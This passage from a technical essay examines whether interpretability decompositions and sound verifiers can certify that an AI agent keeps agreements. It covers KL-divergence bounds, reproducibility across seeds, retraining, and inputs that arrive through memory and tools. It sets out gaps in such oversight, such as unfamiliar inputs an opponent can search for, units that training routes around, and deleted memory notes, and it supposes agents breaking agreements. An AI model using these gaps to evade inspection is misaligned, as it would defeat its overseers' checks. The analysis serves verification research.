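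|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 2 or more | No limit |

After 20 steps of adversarial search, VPD's KL divergence was 0.83. At that divergence, an action with a probability of 0.1 in the simplified account could have a probability of up to 0.74 in the original network. Guaranteeing each probability to within 0.01 requires a KL divergence of at most 0.0002, about 4,000 times smaller. After 160 steps, the divergence is so large that the inequality no longer rules out any probability.

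Pinsker's inequality overestimates how often the original network could take actions that the simplified account makes very unlikely. Suppose the account gives "break the agreement" a probability of one in a million. If the divergence weights errors by the original network's probabilities, as is usual, an exact calculation shows that at a divergence of 0.83 the original network could still choose that action up to about 8% of the time. Keeping that figure below 1% would require a divergence under about 0.08. In this favourable case, VPD's divergence is about ten times too large, rather than 4,000 times.

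These figures compare the simplified account with the original network only on sampled data, so they do not limit what the original network does on other inputs. Even on the sample, 0.83 is an average over 128 texts of 512 tokens each, or 65,536 positions. An average of 0.0002 would still allow a divergence of 13 at a single position, and one such position may be enough for the network to break an agreement.

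An action also usually takes more than one token, and the divergences of successive tokens add up. If each token in a 100-token action has a divergence of 0.0002, the total is 0.02, and the action's probability can shift by up to 0.1. Keeping that shift within 0.01 would require a divergence of about 0.000002 per token.

### Whether certificates need reproducible units

VPD's units agree only partly between seeds, but this doesn't by itself rule out certificates, because it doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code matches its own, whereas DupocBot needs only a proof that its opponent will cooperate. An inspector with a sound verifier is in DupocBot's position and can rely on a proof without needing the units to match.

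Hadad and colleagues give an example in which different circuits are equally valid. A network computes six values from two true-or-false inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines them with XOR:

x₂, x₁, x₁, (x₁ XOR x₂), (x₁ XOR x₂), false

The repeated values cancel, so the output is always x₂. The first value alone gives the same output, and so do the second and fourth together. Two inspectors could each find one of these circuits, which share no values, and both could correctly prove what the network does on every input. VPD's strict condition would reject both circuits, because restoring one of the omitted values can change the output. It would accept only the first five values together. The condition narrows down the possible explanations here, but a certificate doesn't require them to be narrowed down.

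A sound verifier also removes the concern that a developer could train fifty dictionaries and publish the most reassuring one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues require their verifier to return a valid limit whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation cannot raise the proven accuracy above the true accuracy. If fifty decompositions each give a valid limit, the tightest is valid too. Variation between seeds could even help, since each run is another chance to find a decomposition that makes the proof easy.

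Reproducibility matters more when the promise is about a particular unit. Suppose a developer proves that the agent never breaks an agreement while a certain subcomponent's activation is above 2. The second inspector can check this proof using the published vectors, without finding the subcomponent again. But the proof does not show that the subcomponent is active whenever an agreement is in force. If it responds to only 60% of agreements, the certificate is true but doesn't cover the other 40%. The label "agreement" is also an interpretation, and there is less reason to trust it if other runs find no similar unit.

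When inspectors compare agents, if each measures "respect for agreements" with units from a separate run, they may not be measuring the same thing. They can instead compare proven limits on the same action over the same set of inputs, because those limits have the same meaning whichever units were used in the proof. They need matching units only to compare the mechanisms.

The lack of a bound on the remainder is a bigger obstacle to certificates than the low agreement between seeds. Without a bound, even a perfectly reproducible decomposition would certify nothing. If the remainder were provably small, a single decomposition would be enough, even if no other run could reproduce it.

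### When the agent is retrained

A certificate applies to one set of weights, but if a developer fine-tunes the agent, the old proof may still hold if the change is small. In the example with a lead of 0.8 and a remainder of 0.3, it holds if the new weights provably change the difference between the scores by less than 0.5. A larger change requires a new proof, but if the same units recur, the inspector could save work by reusing the old explanation.

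This sometimes works in the toy networks. Gross and colleagues applied the same proof methods to 151 networks trained from different seeds. The second proof in their table gave nearly the same accuracy each time, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. All the networks had learned the same mechanism. In the experiments by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, the networks varied more, and the explanation that worked for some seeds failed for others.

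Somani had a similar failure with a model of about 8,000 parameters. When Somani retrained the model with the same design, the verifier could not confirm that the choice was stable for 64 of the 128 inputs, although it found no wrong choices. Here the cause was a normalisation step that was hard to analyse, and removing it solved the problem.

Another of Somani's experiments gives more reason to doubt promises about named units. He replaced attention heads in the small model with programs, then trained the model further. The training restored the model's performance by routing around the programs, so the model no longer depended on them even though they were still in place. A check that a safety-related unit is still present after fine-tuning could therefore pass even if the unit has stopped affecting the choice, so the inspector also has to prove again that the unit affects it.

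### Unfamiliar inputs, memory and tools

A certificate can cover inputs unlike the training data if they belong to the stated set, while evidence from samples does not extend to them in the same way. VPD learns which subcomponents matter from ordinary text, so its predictions may be wrong on an unusual request, and an opponent can search for such requests. Guarantees of average accuracy have the same weakness. A proven accuracy of 95.3% on Gross and colleagues' task leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might fail, and an opponent needs to find only one failure. If the proof identifies the inputs that passed, the inspector can restrict the certificate to those and treat any other input as a reason not to rely on the agent.

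For an agent with memory and tools, the set of inputs is hard to limit. Its choice may depend on saved notes, search results, messages from other agents and the output of programs it has run. All of these are inputs to the network, so the stated set has to contain everything they might hold. If the agent can read arbitrary web pages, the set has to contain nearly every possible text.

Suppose an inspector has proved from the weights that the agent keeps any agreement that appears in its input. During a long task, the software that manages the agent's memory deletes the note recording an agreement. The agent then breaks that agreement without violating the certificate, because the agreement was no longer in its input. A fuller inspection would also have to cover the memory software, the tools and the rules for turning the network's output into actions, and confirm that the agent runs the inspected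 weights.

Long tasks also weaken guarantees that look strong for a single choice. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking an agreement at each of 100 independent decisions, it has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once. Reducing that overall chance to 1% would require a limit of about 0.01% per decision.
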